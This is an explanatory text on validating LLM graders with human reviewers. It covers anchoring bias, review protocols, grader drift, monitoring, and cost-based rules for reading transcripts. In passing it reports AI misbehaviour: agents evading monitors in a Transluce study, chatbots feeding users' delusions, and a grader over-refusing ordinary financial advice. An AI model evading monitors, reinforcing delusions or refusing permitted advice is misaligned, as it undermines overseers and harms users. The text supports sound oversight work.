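Many severe flags may also come from the same problem. In Transluce's study, one user accounted for 41 of the severe cases of monitor evasion, almost half of the total, possibly because that user's projects had unusually explicit review rules. If 100 of the shop's severe flags came from one broken refund function, an engineer could probably find the fault by reading ten of the transcripts. Reading the other 90 would take 15 hours, but the shop should still do it if it needs to know which customers it owes money.

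In practice, the shop wouldn't know how many real failures each group contains until people had read some of the transcripts. It could spend the first 40 hours reading a few dozen from each group, then divide the other 360 hours among the groups according to how many failures they found.

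## How seeing the machine's verdict changes the reviewer's

After choosing which transcripts people read, the shop has to decide whether to show them the grader's verdict too. In independent labelling, a reviewer gets the transcript and the action log and decides whether the assistant made a false claim. In approval, the reviewer also sees the grader's verdict, often with the reason for it, and accepts or overturns it. In both cases a person reads the transcript and chooses a label, but people who see a verdict first tend to agree with it.

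### Anchoring and automation bias

Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first answer one sees. If reviewers read "flagged: refund never issued" before reading the conversation, they start from that answer and need a reason to move away from it. Automation bias means relying too much on advice because it comes from a machine. A colleague's label can also anchor a reviewer, but a reviewer with automation bias would check it more carefully than the automated grader's label.

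In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) measured these effects on a task with known answers. They showed 2,784 people tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure "according to the AI", and asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures and planted errors in some. People caught 82% of misspelt numbers but only 31% of the errors that they could spot only by understanding the rules for what counts as an emission. This suggests that the shop's reviewers would notice a grader's misquotation much more often than its misreading of the rubric.

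Some participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer wrong figures but also fewer right ones, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. Many review tools create a similar imbalance when confirming a flag takes one click but overturning it requires a written reason. The shop should require the same effort for both.

A bonus for the most accurate participants made no difference. People who had expressed scepticism about AI in a survey a week earlier caught more errors than those who liked it, but they also rejected more correct figures.

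### What suggestions do to labels

Beck and colleagues' task had right answers, but many failure labels depend more on judgement, as did the labels in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025). The researchers hired 410 people, who made over 7,000 annotations of excerpts from community conversations in New York and Boston. For the New York excerpts, which were about health and vaccine decisions, people chose from 20 labels such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people read each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

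One group saw no suggestions. The others saw labels suggested by a language model, either as a plain list, as a list identified as AI-generated, or already highlighted on the form. The main experiment used GPT-4 and the New York excerpts. The researchers repeated the plain-list condition with Llama 3.1 and with the Boston excerpts.

| New York excerpts | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
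| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66 to 79 seconds |
| GPT-4's labels also chosen by at least three of five people | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| GPT-4's labels also chosen by all five people | 8% | 28% to 38% |

People who saw the suggestions took longer, although an extra question about the suggestions' quality may account for some of the increase. They reported more confidence in their answers. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often as people who didn't see the suggestions, so they hadn't stopped reading.

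GPT-4's suggestions could change the conclusions of a study. Without them, people found only four excerpts in which someone said they based vaccine decisions on data, compared with 19 when they had GPT-4's list.

Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against both sets of human labels using F1, which combines precision and sensitivity. GPT-4's average F1 rose from 0.47 against the independent labels to 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its list. For "health education and support", it rose from 0.20 to 0.76. Llama's average rose from 0.44 to 0.79 against labels from people who had seen Llama's list, although neither model had become any better at the task.

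The labellers were crowdworkers judging ambiguous material, and the models are now old. Experts with a clear rubric might be less swayed by suggestions. Some of the 15 extra excerpts may be real cases that people had overlooked, since 20 labels are hard to keep in mind. The experiment can't separate reminders from undue influence, but either one makes the assisted labels unsuitable for scoring the model that made the suggestions.

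### Why approval makes validation circular

Validation compares the grader's labels with the reviewer's to find the grader's mistakes. If the grader's verdict influences the reviewer, some of those mistakes get into the reviewer's labels too, and the comparison counts them as correct.

On the shop's balanced test set, the grader misses 50 failures and wrongly flags 10 good transcripts. If reviewers see its verdicts, correct half of these 60 mistakes and accept the rest, measured agreement rises from 94% to 97%, sensitivity from 90% to about 95%, and specificity from 98% to 99%. If they accepted every verdict, all three measures would be 100%.

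Calibrating on these labels would roughly triple the shop's corrected failure rate, as would calibrating on the transcripts used to tune the grader.

In *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a study of persuasion by covert AI agents, a language model labelled 400 passages for cognitive biases, and two people marked each label right or wrong. The study built each person's reference labels by flipping the machine's label wherever that person had rejected it. Kappa between the machine's labels and these corrected labels ranged from 0.715 to 1.000, depending on the category. Kappa therefore reflects how often people objected to a label they could see. People who labelled the passages without seeing the machine's labels might have agreed with it less often.

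### One labeller, two protocols

*Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) reports results from both protocols. The study examines how language models break a required output format, for example by exceeding a character limit. A rule-based program sorted the failures into categories, and Verma checked the sorting by hand.

During development, Verma labelled 144 failures with the program's category visible and agreed with it on 140 (97%). Verma then froze the program, labelled 100 new failures with its category hidden, and agreed with it on 69.

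The 28-point gap doesn't measure the size of the anchoring effect, because too much else changed between the rounds. The failures were different, and the second set covered only three categories. The first round had exposed a fault in the program, which Verma fixed before calculating the 97%. Verma had also consulted an AI assistant in the first round but not in the second. One person, who had also written the program, did all the labelling.

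The blind labels weren't always better, either. In 18 of the 31 disagreements, the program flagged a text as too long, which Verma couldn't confirm by eye. When Verma checked all 31 against the recorded errors, the program had followed its definitions every time. Verma considers the gap consistent with anchoring, which seems fair, since a reviewer who sees the label can easily agree about a length without counting. But hiding the verdict doesn't help a reviewer who lacks the evidence to reach one. Verma needed a character counter, just as the shop's reviewers need the action log.

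### What people overlook on their own

People miss things, which is the best argument for showing them the machine's output. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) studied labels that the language-learning company Duolingo gives to short texts, such as whether the speaker must be an adult or a vegetarian. Compared with the final labels, Duolingo's original human annotators were nearly always right when they applied a label (precision was above 90% for eight of the nine labels), but they often found only about half of the texts that deserved one. A language model caught some that they had missed, including the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which suggests a vegetarian speaker.

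People probably miss less than that in ordinary work. The researchers had chosen many texts where the model disagreed with the original label, which raised the share of human mistakes in the sample. They had also revised the guidelines, so some apparent misses may have been correct under the old guidelines.

Gao and colleagues knew about Schroeder's results and adopted a compromise. Annotators label each text before they see any model output. A senior expert then reviews some of the cases where the annotator's label differs from the model's, and keeps the annotator's label unless there is clear evidence against it. The model's labels can still help the expert find an annotator's oversight, but they can't influence the annotator's first judgement.

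The shop could do the same, as long as it keeps the first labels. If reviewers reconsider only the transcripts where they disagree with the grader, every change moves their labels towards the grader's, and mistakes that both made stay hidden. The shop should therefore use the first labels to report agreement. For the final labels, adjudicators should also reread a random sample of the transcripts where reviewer and grader agreed.

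Knowing which label came from the machine can bias an adjudicator. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), an expert compared human and model labels for messages from schoolteachers without knowing the source of either. The expert preferred the human label 51.5% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split, and preferred the model's reading for several labels on which the human coders had agreed.

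Seeing automated findings can have a large effect on reviewers' verdicts, but the effect is hard to interpret. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026), people reviewed 60 short AI-generated video ads for products. With the automated judges' findings on screen, the majority of reviewers marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes. Two reviewers who saw the same ads without the findings marked 26% on average. One of these two had reviewed the ads both ways, two weeks apart, and marked 57% with the findings and 19% without.

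Reviewers accepted 75% of the product judge's findings, but on a separate set of scenes that people had labelled blind, only 46% of its flags were correct. The gap could be due to automation bias, or the 60 ads in the review could have had more defects. When reviewers had no findings to look at, they marked far fewer scenes, even in the longer reviews, so time alone doesn't explain the extra marks they made with findings. Agarwaal and colleagues can't tell how many of those extra marks were right.

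Reviewers can also get help without seeing a verdict. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people check the accuracy of AI-written sentences with different kinds of assistance. On the 280 sentences where the AI checker was least confident, they compared the following:

- With no help, people were right on 71.3% of the sentences the AI had judged correctly and 61.5% of those it had misjudged.
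- With the AI's search results and quotations from web pages, they were right on 79.3% and 64.0%. The first gain was statistically significant and the second was not.
- With the AI's reasoning and verdict as well, they were right on about 85% of the sentences it had judged correctly, but did significantly worse than unaided people on those it had misjudged.

When the researchers repeated the test with more practised people, showing the evidence alone no longer helped, and showing the reasoning, verdict and confidence together made accuracy worse. This is a good reason for the shop to show reviewers the payment record and the relevant turns but not the grader's opinion. Reviewers can still be misled if the grader picks the wrong turns, so they should also have access to the whole transcript.

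### Long transcripts, fatigue and distress

These experiments used short material. Schroeder's excerpts averaged 592 characters, and the ads lasted 15 seconds. Anchoring may be stronger with a 40-turn transcript, because checking a verdict takes more work and people reject fewer suggestions when rejecting them takes effort. The effect is probably worse for passes than for flags, because a reviewer can check a flag by reading the quoted claim and the log but has to read everything to show that a pass is wrong.

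Long sessions wear reviewers down too. One of Agarwaal's reviewers went through 60 ads without seeing the judges' findings, and marked the product as wrong in 25% of scenes in the first 20 ads, 21% in the next 20 and 12% in the last 20. The median review time fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. The same person's marks on the same ads had shown no such decline when the findings were visible. This is only one reviewer, but the shop could easily look for the same pattern in its own records.

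A queue full of false alarms can teach reviewers to dismiss flags. Hospitals have the most evidence of this. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* found that only 7.3% of one system's alerts were clinically appropriate, and suggested that physicians overrode them out of habit. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, and in some hospitals nurses avoided the alarms or switched them off. The shop's flags are right 18.4% of the time, and MagicSchool's old graders were right far less often than the hospital alerts.

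Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two possible causes of alert fatigue: too much work and repeated exposure to the same alert. Shorter shifts help with overload, but if the same harmless phrase keeps triggering the grader, the remedy is to fix the rubric.

When the machine is usually right, reviewers may become too willing to approve. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of the period to 36.8% in the second, and they left fewer comments. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. The agents may have improved, so the higher approval rate doesn't show that the reviewers became careless.

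People also miss more failures when failures are rare, even without seeing a verdict. In a laboratory search task described in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, found that students missed an average of 51.1% of cancerous blood cells when one image in ten showed one. Adding votes raised the majority's miss rate, because the average student missed more than half of the cancerous cells.

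The shop's audit of passed transcripts is this kind of task, though reading text may differ from scanning images. In a field experiment, Epping and colleagues added practice images with known answers. People missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the practice images contained one than when a fifth did, but they also raised more false alarms. The shop could mix known failures into the audit and tell reviewers afterwards whether they had caught them. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that such insertions improved sensitivity no more than having two people screen each case.

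These experiments used emissions tables and product ads, which don't upset people, so they can't show how reading about suicide or abuse affects reviewers or their labels. It still makes sense to limit the time anyone spends on such transcripts, let people decline them, and avoid unnecessary second readings. A content warning on each flagged transcript would reveal the grader's verdict, so a team that wants independent labels should put the warning on the whole batch.

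### Choosing a protocol and reporting it

Reviewers who produce reference labels should work independently of the grader. They should have the rubric and all the evidence, but not the grader's verdict, explanation or confidence score. The sample also has to mix flagged and passed transcripts, since reviewers who know that every transcript came from the flag queue already know the verdict. If the team wants to use the grader to catch oversights, it can show reviewers the grader's output after saving their first labels.

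Asking reviewers to approve or reject the machine's verdict works well for confirming flags, because the aim is to find problems quickly and reviewers need to know what to look for. They should see the quoted claim next to the log entry needed to check it. To measure how much the flags influence them, the shop can send some flagged transcripts, mixed with ones the machine passed, to other reviewers without the verdicts. If those reviewers find no problem in many of the transcripts whose flags the first group confirmed, the confirmed count is probably too high.

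A published validation should state whether reviewers saw the grader's output before choosing a label, and which parts they saw. It should also report what share of the transcripts in their queue were flagged, how many verdicts they overturned in each direction, and any help they had from another model. *ROBoto2* (2025), a tool for assessing the risk of bias in clinical trials, discloses that its experts could see and edit the model's answers, and that counting their edits can't rule out that the model influenced the answers they left unchanged.

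## When a validated grader stops being reliable

Suppose people who never saw the grader's verdicts have confirmed that it catches 90% of the shop's failures and passes 98% of its good transcripts. Those figures apply to the version of the grader, the rubric, and the assistant that were tested, and to the languages and kinds of conversation in the test set. If any of these changes, the figures may be wrong. The shop may not know about the change, because a vendor can update the grader's model without notice and customers can start asking about new things.

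### A new version of the grader

A newer model is not always a stricter grader, though developers often expect it to be. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had older and newer versions of three models score the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on a small set of test proposals, but on a broader set the difference could have been chance. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so it had almost stopped distinguishing good proposals from bad. It still wrote a specific explanation for each one, so someone spot-checking the explanations would probably not have noticed the problem.

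Newer graders aren't reliably more accurate either. Yang and colleagues made 18 comparisons between neighbouring sizes or releases of two model families, and only two showed a statistically significant gain. Both came from replacing the smallest Qwen3 model with the next size up.

Zhang and Yang recommend testing the new version before switching, using about 200 calls on a small set of cases of known quality. If the new version gives most cases the same score, developers should not use it. If it ranks the cases in a different order, they should rescore their old results or keep the old version. If it only scores everything higher or lower, they can adjust for the difference. The shop's grader gives only a pass or a fail, so the shop has no scale to adjust and would have to measure sensitivity and specificity again. It would also need to use its own transcripts, since the Mistral model that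 failed on research proposals could still tell good code reviews from bad ones.

### Rewording the rubric

Developers frequently edit rubrics, often just to make them clearer. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested how much the wording matters by giving graders the same records of AI agents' actions with different versions of a safety policy. Their graders were four small, cheap models of the kind companies use for bulk grading, and they later added the larger GPT-5.6 Sol.

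The first of their three tests rewrote the policy without changing its meaning, by changing the sentence structure, replacing words with synonyms, or moving the exceptions into a section at the front. Three people had to agree that each rewrite left the policy's scope, exceptions, burden of proof and three other features unchanged. The researchers also ran the original policy three times to measure how often graders change their verdicts anyway, and subtracted this normal variation. Moving the exceptions had the largest effect on DeepSeek-V3.2, flipping 9.1% of its verdicts above normal variation. The paper reports this as the maximum, but its detailed results include 10.4% for Gemini 3 Flash after changes in sentence structure. Averaged over the three kinds of rewrite, the excess ranged from 1.1% to 7.6% for the four small models.

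In one case, an agent republished public health information, and people labelled this safe under both a strict and a lenient standard. DeepSeek also labelled it safe all three times. When "must not" in the policy was changed to "is prohibited from", DeepSeek labelled the same record unsafe.

Small effects like these matter when failures are rare. If a rewording turned 1% of the shop's passes into flags, reviewers would receive nearly 1,000 extra flags, and the raw flag rate would rise from 2.4% to 3.4% with no change in the assistant. Text that has nothing to do with the rules can also affect verdicts. When Weng and colleagues added details such as version numbers and review notes to the policy, GPT-5.4-mini changed 10.5% of its verdicts, compared with 6.8% when the policy was unchanged. The shop should therefore record the rubric's version number in its logs rather than in the grader's instructions.

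The second test checked that graders change their verdicts when the policy's meaning changes. Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one flipped between 32% and 71% of verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe. For every grader, this change flipped at least three times as many verdicts as any of the cosmetic rewrites, which doesn't support Weng and colleagues' conclusion that graders react to real and cosmetic changes with "comparable strength". Their evidence does show that an edit meant only to clarify a policy can change the failure rate.

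The third test checked whether flips happen mainly on ambiguous cases, where people also disagree. Between 18% and 43% of each small model's flips were on clear cases after a rewrite that kept the meaning. The researchers treat this range as an upper bound because moving an exception to the front may give it more emphasis. Without the rewrites that moved an exception, the range is 15% to 34%.

These percentages are shares of flips, not of verdicts, and they include flips that would have happened without any rewording. About half of the cases were clear, and three of the five kinds of rewrite in this test kept the meaning, so roughly 30% of flips would fall in this category if they were scattered at random. The result therefore shows that flips were not concentrated on the ambiguous cases, but it does not show that rewording caused all of them. For example, rewording flipped GPT-5.6 Sol's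 verdicts no more often than rerunning the original policy did, yet 31% of its flips fell in this category.

Weng and colleagues propose that anyone publishing a grader's results should include a "Judge Card". It names the exact model version, the date of the test, the policy and the cases, and records how the developers handled replies that their program couldn't read. It also gives the normal variation, the results of all three tests, and a summary score from 0 to 1:

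score = 1 − 5 × (0.4 × excess flip rate + 0.3 × share of strict-to-lenient flips in the wrong direction + 0.3 × share of flips on clear cases after equivalent rewrites)

A card's separate entries are more useful than its score. The researchers chose their own weights, and the last term dominates, so GPT-5.6 Sol scores 0.54 and GPT-5.4-mini scores 0.70, even though only GPT-5.4-mini showed any excess flips. A card also applies only to the policy it was made for. With a second safety policy, GPT-5.4-mini went from the least sensitive of the four small models to the most sensitive. Scores can also change over time. DeepSeek's rose from 0.28 to 0.48 when the researchers repeated the test later.

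### Changing the definition of harm

A grader may also fail to follow a change that the developers intended. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 graders for this, using material in five languages. One set contained 779 prompts written by people in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, and two more sets were in English. Professional annotators had labelled the 779 prompts by topic and severity, so the researchers could work out the correct verdict under any policy.

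One study compared a standard safety policy with two altered ones. The first altered policy classified any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. The second classified any mention of a sensitive topic as unsafe, even a request for information about where to get help. On the multilingual set, the altered policies should have changed over 15% of verdicts, but the graders changed only about 5% on average. Their accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points.

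The graders were also about as accurate with no policy as with the standard one. High agreement with people under a standard policy may therefore show only that the policy resembles the one the model learned in training. The shop can check how much the definition in its rubric affects the verdicts by removing it and running the grader again.

The graders could follow the altered policies better than these results suggest. When Alloula and colleagues kept the same rules but removed all mention of safety and asked for "1" or "2" instead of "safe" or "unsafe", the graders changed more than twice as many verdicts in response to the new policies, though still fewer than they should have. Most graders could also apply an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe. But the Claude models and a small model, Tiny Aya, got 15% to 45% of cases wrong when the prompts were harmful but unrelated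 to sport. A shop grader told to flag only false claims might similarly flag a conversation because a customer used violent language.

Weng and colleagues' second test, in which graders responded strongly to a new policy, doesn't necessarily contradict this. It measured how many verdicts changed and in which direction, but not whether the right ones changed. The new policy was also looser throughout, which may be easier to follow than a policy that becomes stricter on one topic and looser on another. A company with unusual rules should test its grader on cases where those rules and ordinary safety rules give different answers.

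### From violence to financial advice

A grader that does well on one subject may do badly on another. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared overt harms such as violence with advice in regulated fields such as finance and with automated decisions about people, such as hiring. Six models graded GPT-4o mini's replies in English and in machine translations into five other languages.

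| English replies | Matching safety verdicts | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and other overt harms | 92% | 0.60 |
| Regulated advice and decisions about people | 74% | −0.04 |

Agreement among the graders on the advice replies was no better than chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of these replies unsafe, on the grounds that an AI should not give such advice, while the other graders rated most of them safe.

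The study had no human labels, so it measures the graders' consistency, not their accuracy. Haiku may have been the only grader to detect unsafe advice, or it may have raised hundreds of false alarms. A consistent grader can also be useless for finding failures. GPT-4o mini gave every advice reply the same safety verdict in all six languages. The comparison between subjects isn't quite fair either, because most replies to the violent requests were refusals or standard warnings, which are easy to grade. Still, graders that disagree this much can't all be right, so it is reasonable to conclude that a grader validated on violence needs separate validation for financial advice.

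Grading also varied by language. For overt harms, alpha between the graders fell from 0.60 in English to 0.42 in Telugu. In one advice case, Gemini 2.5 Flash called the Hindi version of a reply unsafe because it lacked a warning, but called the English original safe although it lacked the same warning. Some of these differences may come from the translations, which is a good reason to validate on conversations that customers wrote in each language.

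### A different style of reply

Replacing the assistant's model usually changes how it writes, even when it makes the same mistakes. In *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025), changing only the style of the replies raised one safety grader's miss rate from 12% to 36%. People labelled the restyled replies almost exactly as before. The test used four open models that are now old, and only 50 of its examples were harmful.

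Vishnubhotla and colleagues ran a newer but weaker test. They had a model rewrite each advice reply in ten ways, for example more formally or at greater length. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave matching safety verdicts on different versions of a reply 78% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 85% of the time. The other four graders were above 97%, but they gave nearly all the replies the same verdict anyway. Some rewrites made the advice more or less confident, which could reasonably affect its safety, and nobody relabelled them by hand. Style probably still affects newer graders, but this test can't show whether it raises their miss rate by around 0.24.

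The VERA-MH study supports the same conclusion, since GPT-4o agreed with clinicians much more closely about one chatbot's conversations than about another's. If the shop's next assistant writes longer and more apologetic replies, the shop will need to measure the grader's error rates on those replies.

### New kinds of conversation

The grader, rubric and assistant can all stay the same while the conversations change. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) studied this in *PromptOps*, using German and English conversations between customers and shopping chatbots that people had scored from 1 to 5 for problems such as bias and toxicity. They gave a grader 500 conversation turns and abruptly changed the mix of high-scoring and low-scoring turns partway through. Meanwhile, a program kept revising the grader's instructions to match the human scores it had seen so far.

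In one set of runs, the grader's average error before the change was 58% lower with revised instructions than with unrevised ones. Just after the change, it was 12% higher with the revised instructions. After further revisions, it was 25% lower by the end. Kleinkop and colleagues think the instructions may have become too specialized for the earlier conversations, though they haven't shown this. Their program also received a perfect human score immediately after every turn, which no shop could arrange.

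New vocabulary is easier to handle. Alloula and colleagues wrote 194 English prompts that used slang or referred to events from after July 2024, most of which the graders would not have seen in training. Adding a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the average F1 score by 0.06, while irrelevant explanations did no noticeable harm. If the shop launches a returns scheme called "SwapBack", it should explain the name in the rubric.

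### What to monitor

When the flag rate jumps, developers need to know whether the assistant or the grader has changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) distinguishes the two using a fixed set of answers that people have already scored. The current grader regularly rescores answers from this set. The assistant can't affect these answers, so if the gap between the grader's scores and the human scores changes, the grader must have changed.

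Checking for such a change after every new score is risky, because repeated checks give chance many opportunities to set off the alarm. An ordinary statistical test, repeated after each new score, raised a false alarm in 75% of Li's simulated runs in which nothing had changed. Li's method works like a series of fair bets. It starts with a total of 1 and updates it after each rescored answer:

new total = old total × (1 + stake × (usual gap − current gap))

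The stake depends only on earlier results. If the grader hasn't changed, the number in the outer brackets averages 1, so the total doesn't grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 100 is then at most 1 in 100, no matter how often anyone checks. A second total with the opposite sign can reveal changes in the other direction.

Li tested this with a real change of grader, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash. With 200 fixed answers and one rescored for every five new items, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on chatbot replies, typically after about 500 items, and in 50 of 60 runs on summaries. With 50 fixed answers and one rescored for every 20 new items, it detected the change in only 7% of runs. When Li instead gave the grader stricter instructions, the method correctly identified the grader as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot replies and wrongly identified the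 product in the other ten. The product had also got worse in half of the 120 runs, but the method reports only the grader problem in such cases, so developers who fix the grader should check the product again afterwards.

A fixed test set is most useful for showing that the grader has begun to miss failures. Suppose the shop has 100,000 conversations a month, and an update cuts the grader's sensitivity from 90% to 45%. On the balanced test set, the grader would catch 225 of the 500 failures instead of 450, an obvious drop. In real traffic, flags would fall from about 81 a day to 74, well within normal daily variation. The monthly total would fall from 2,440 to 2,215, but it would fall to almost the same number if the grader were unchanged and the assistant failed half as often.

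An alarm on the flag rate catches a rise in false flags better than the balanced set does. If the grader began wrongly flagging 3% of good transcripts instead of 2%, the balanced set would show about 15 false flags instead of 10, which is easy to dismiss as chance. In real traffic, flags would jump from 81 a day to about 114. The alarm doesn't show why the rate changed, however. When a vendor's upgrade cut MagicSchool's pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, any alarm would have gone off, but only a rerun of fixed cases could have quickly shown that the grader was responsible.

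Neither check shows how well the grader handles a new assistant or new kinds of conversation. People need to label current transcripts to find that out. Labeling the flagged ones gives a precise estimate of the false positive rate, which is the share of good transcripts that the grader flags, because this rate almost exactly equals the flag rate multiplied by the share of flags that reviewers reject. Reading 200 flags would take the shop 33 hours and estimate the false positive rate to within about 0.13 percentage points.

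Missed failures are harder to estimate because so few of the conversations the grader now passes contain one. Planting false refund claims in recent conversations, as described earlier, at least tests the grader on the new assistant's style and on current topics.

| What changed | Fixed labelled set | Fresh human labels | Flag-rate alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader's model or rubric wording | Detects it and shows the cause | Detect it slowly | Detects large shifts |
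| Assistant's style | Can't detect it | Detect it | Detects it if flags change |
| Customers' topics or languages | Can't detect it | Detect it if each group has enough labels | Detects it if flags change |
| Shop's definition of a failure | Needs new labels first | Detect it if reviewers use the new definition | Can't show whether the grader follows it |

The shop should rerun the fixed set before switching to a new grader or rubric, and every week in case the vendor changes something unannounced. It should collect fresh labels after each new version of the assistant and whenever it adds a language or product line. It should also replace the fixed set from time to time, because old transcripts gradually stop resembling current ones, and a team that keeps adjusting its grader to pass the same cases will end up with a grader tuned to those cases.

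The shop should also count the grader's replies that its program can't read. Gemini 3 Flash returned badly formatted verdicts on 55 of Weng and colleagues' 300 cases. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, the program counted an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A without recording how often this happened, so they couldn't tell how much it affected the results. If the shop's program treated unreadable verdicts as passes, a change in the grader's formatting could make failures seem to disappear.

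## When human review is essential

Labelling fresh transcripts after every change takes a lot of time, so developers ask how much of it they could skip. The usual answer is that automated grading needs human review, which can mean two things. One is that developers need some human labels to know how often a grader is wrong. The other is that a person must read a particular transcript before anyone relies on the grader's verdict. The shop can accept the first claim and still leave 98% of its transcripts unread, as in the 400-hour plan.

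### Human labels and the grader's error rates

The argument that some human labels are always necessary goes like this:

1. A grader's error rate is the share of its verdicts that differ from the correct label.
2. The correct label is the one that qualified people reach when they apply the rubric to all the evidence.
3. Neither the grader's own verdicts nor other models' verdicts show how often it departs from that label.
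4. Therefore, nobody can know the error rate until qualified people have labelled some transcripts without relying on the grader.

Arithmetic supports step 3, because the flag rate alone can't determine the three unknown numbers it depends on: prevalence, sensitivity and specificity. The shop would see the same 2.44% flag rate if no transcripts contained failures and the grader wrongly flagged 2.44% of them, or if 2.7% contained failures and the grader caught 90% of those with no false alarms.

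Statisticians can estimate graders' accuracy without human labels. If three graders each pass or fail every transcript, there are eight possible combinations of verdicts, which give seven independent frequencies. There are also seven unknowns, the prevalence of failures and each grader's sensitivity and specificity, so one can solve for all of them. The method assumes that the graders do better than chance and make their mistakes independently. If the shop's three graders always agreed, even on the 50 misses and the 1,990 false alarms, the method would wrongly estimate that all three were perfect and that the failure rate was 2.44%. Detecting this error would require labels from outside the group of graders.

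Step 2 doesn't always require people to read every transcript. A program can label thousands of them correctly by comparing the refunds an assistant mentions with the payment log. People still have to decide which words count as claiming a refund, and they should check some of the program's labels, since people rejected most of the "ignored value" failures planted in SAGE. But they may need to read only a few dozen transcripts to do this.

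### Whether to read a particular transcript

The case for reading one particular transcript is a calculation about costs.

1. The grader's verdict on this transcript may be wrong.
2. If it is wrong, relying on it will cause a loss.
3. A reviewer would notice the error in time to prevent the loss.
4. The loss, multiplied by the chance of an error, is greater than the cost of reading.
5. Therefore, a person should read this transcript.

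As a rule, a person should review the transcript when

chance that the verdict is wrong × cost of the error > cost of review

Suppose it costs the shop $5 to have someone spend ten minutes reading a transcript. Of the 97,560 transcripts the grader passed, 50 contain a failure, so each has about a 0.05% chance of containing one. Reading a passed transcript is worthwhile only if a missed failure would cost more than about $10,000 ($5 / 0.0005). If a typical missed failure costs a customer a $60 refund, the expected loss is three cents per transcript. Reading every passed transcript would cost about $488,000, or nearly $9,800 for each failure found.

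82% of flags are wrong. Having a person check a flag is worth the expense if acting on a false one would cost more than about $6, which is what an engineer's time costs for a few minutes of looking for a fault that isn't there.

A few transcripts that the grader passed are also worth reading individually. Suppose a customer asks to return a recalled heater and the assistant says it has arranged the collection. If a false claim could lead to a $1 million fire, the expected loss is $500, a hundred times the cost of reading the transcript. The grader gives no severity rating to a failure it missed, so the shop has to find such transcripts by subject, for example by searching for recalled products.

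A random sample of ordinary passes can be worth reading even though, under the rule, no single one is worth $5, because the sample also gives the shop information about the transcripts it doesn't read. Reading the 900 confident passes in the 400-hour plan would cost $4,500. If the assistant had started making a new false claim in one of every 200 passed conversations, customers would lose about $29,000 a month, at $60 per claim. If nobody would otherwise notice for a year, reading the sample is worth the $4,500 as long as the chance of such a fault is above about 1.3%.

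Step 3 is easy to overlook. If reviewers notice only half of the failures in the passes they read, as the students looking for cancerous cells did, the break-even cost doubles to $20,000. Uncertainty about the grader's miss rate lowers the break-even cost. A shop that has read 1,000 passes and found no failures can rule out only a miss rate above about 0.3%, and at that rate the break-even cost is about $1,700. It makes sense to use the 0.3% rate for severe cases. The cost of an error should also include what the customer loses, or the shop will conclude that errors whose losses fall on customers aren't worth checking for.

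### Six hard cases

When a new kind of failure appears, the rule can't help at first, because nobody has told the grader what to look for and its error rate is unknown. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations in which chatbots seemed to feed users' delusions. The logs came from 19 people who reported psychological harm, and were shared by them or their families. Five researchers read samples from all the logs and read three in full, and the team drew up 53 labels, which it later cut to 28. A Gemini model then applied them to 391,562 messages. On 560 messages that people had also labelled, agreement between the model and the people (kappa 0.566) was slightly lower than agreement among the people (0.613). Reviewers doing this work must be able to recognize a pattern that has no name yet, which takes more expertise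 than applying a finished codebook. Moore's team included a psychiatrist and a psychologist.

Possible suicide risk calls for a clinician trained to assess it. Missing a case is so serious that clinicians should read every flagged conversation that another safeguard hasn't already dealt with. They should also read conversations the grader passed if the user mentions self-harm, since even the best VERA-MH grader missed 15% of the most serious cases. If each of the 276 readings in the Ash audit cost $20, finding the three conversations without crisis resources cost about $1,840 each, which is a small amount given what is at stake. A live product also needs someone on duty, because an audit weeks later can't help the user.

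The threshold for a flag should depend on the purpose too. Moore and colleagues had their grader score each message from 0 to 10 and usually counted a score of at least 7 as a match, but they required at least 9 for the labels about harm, to make those flags more reliable. The higher threshold suits a paper like theirs, which reports 69 validated messages expressing suicidal thoughts. A company trying to find people at risk should use a lower threshold and have people review the additional flags.

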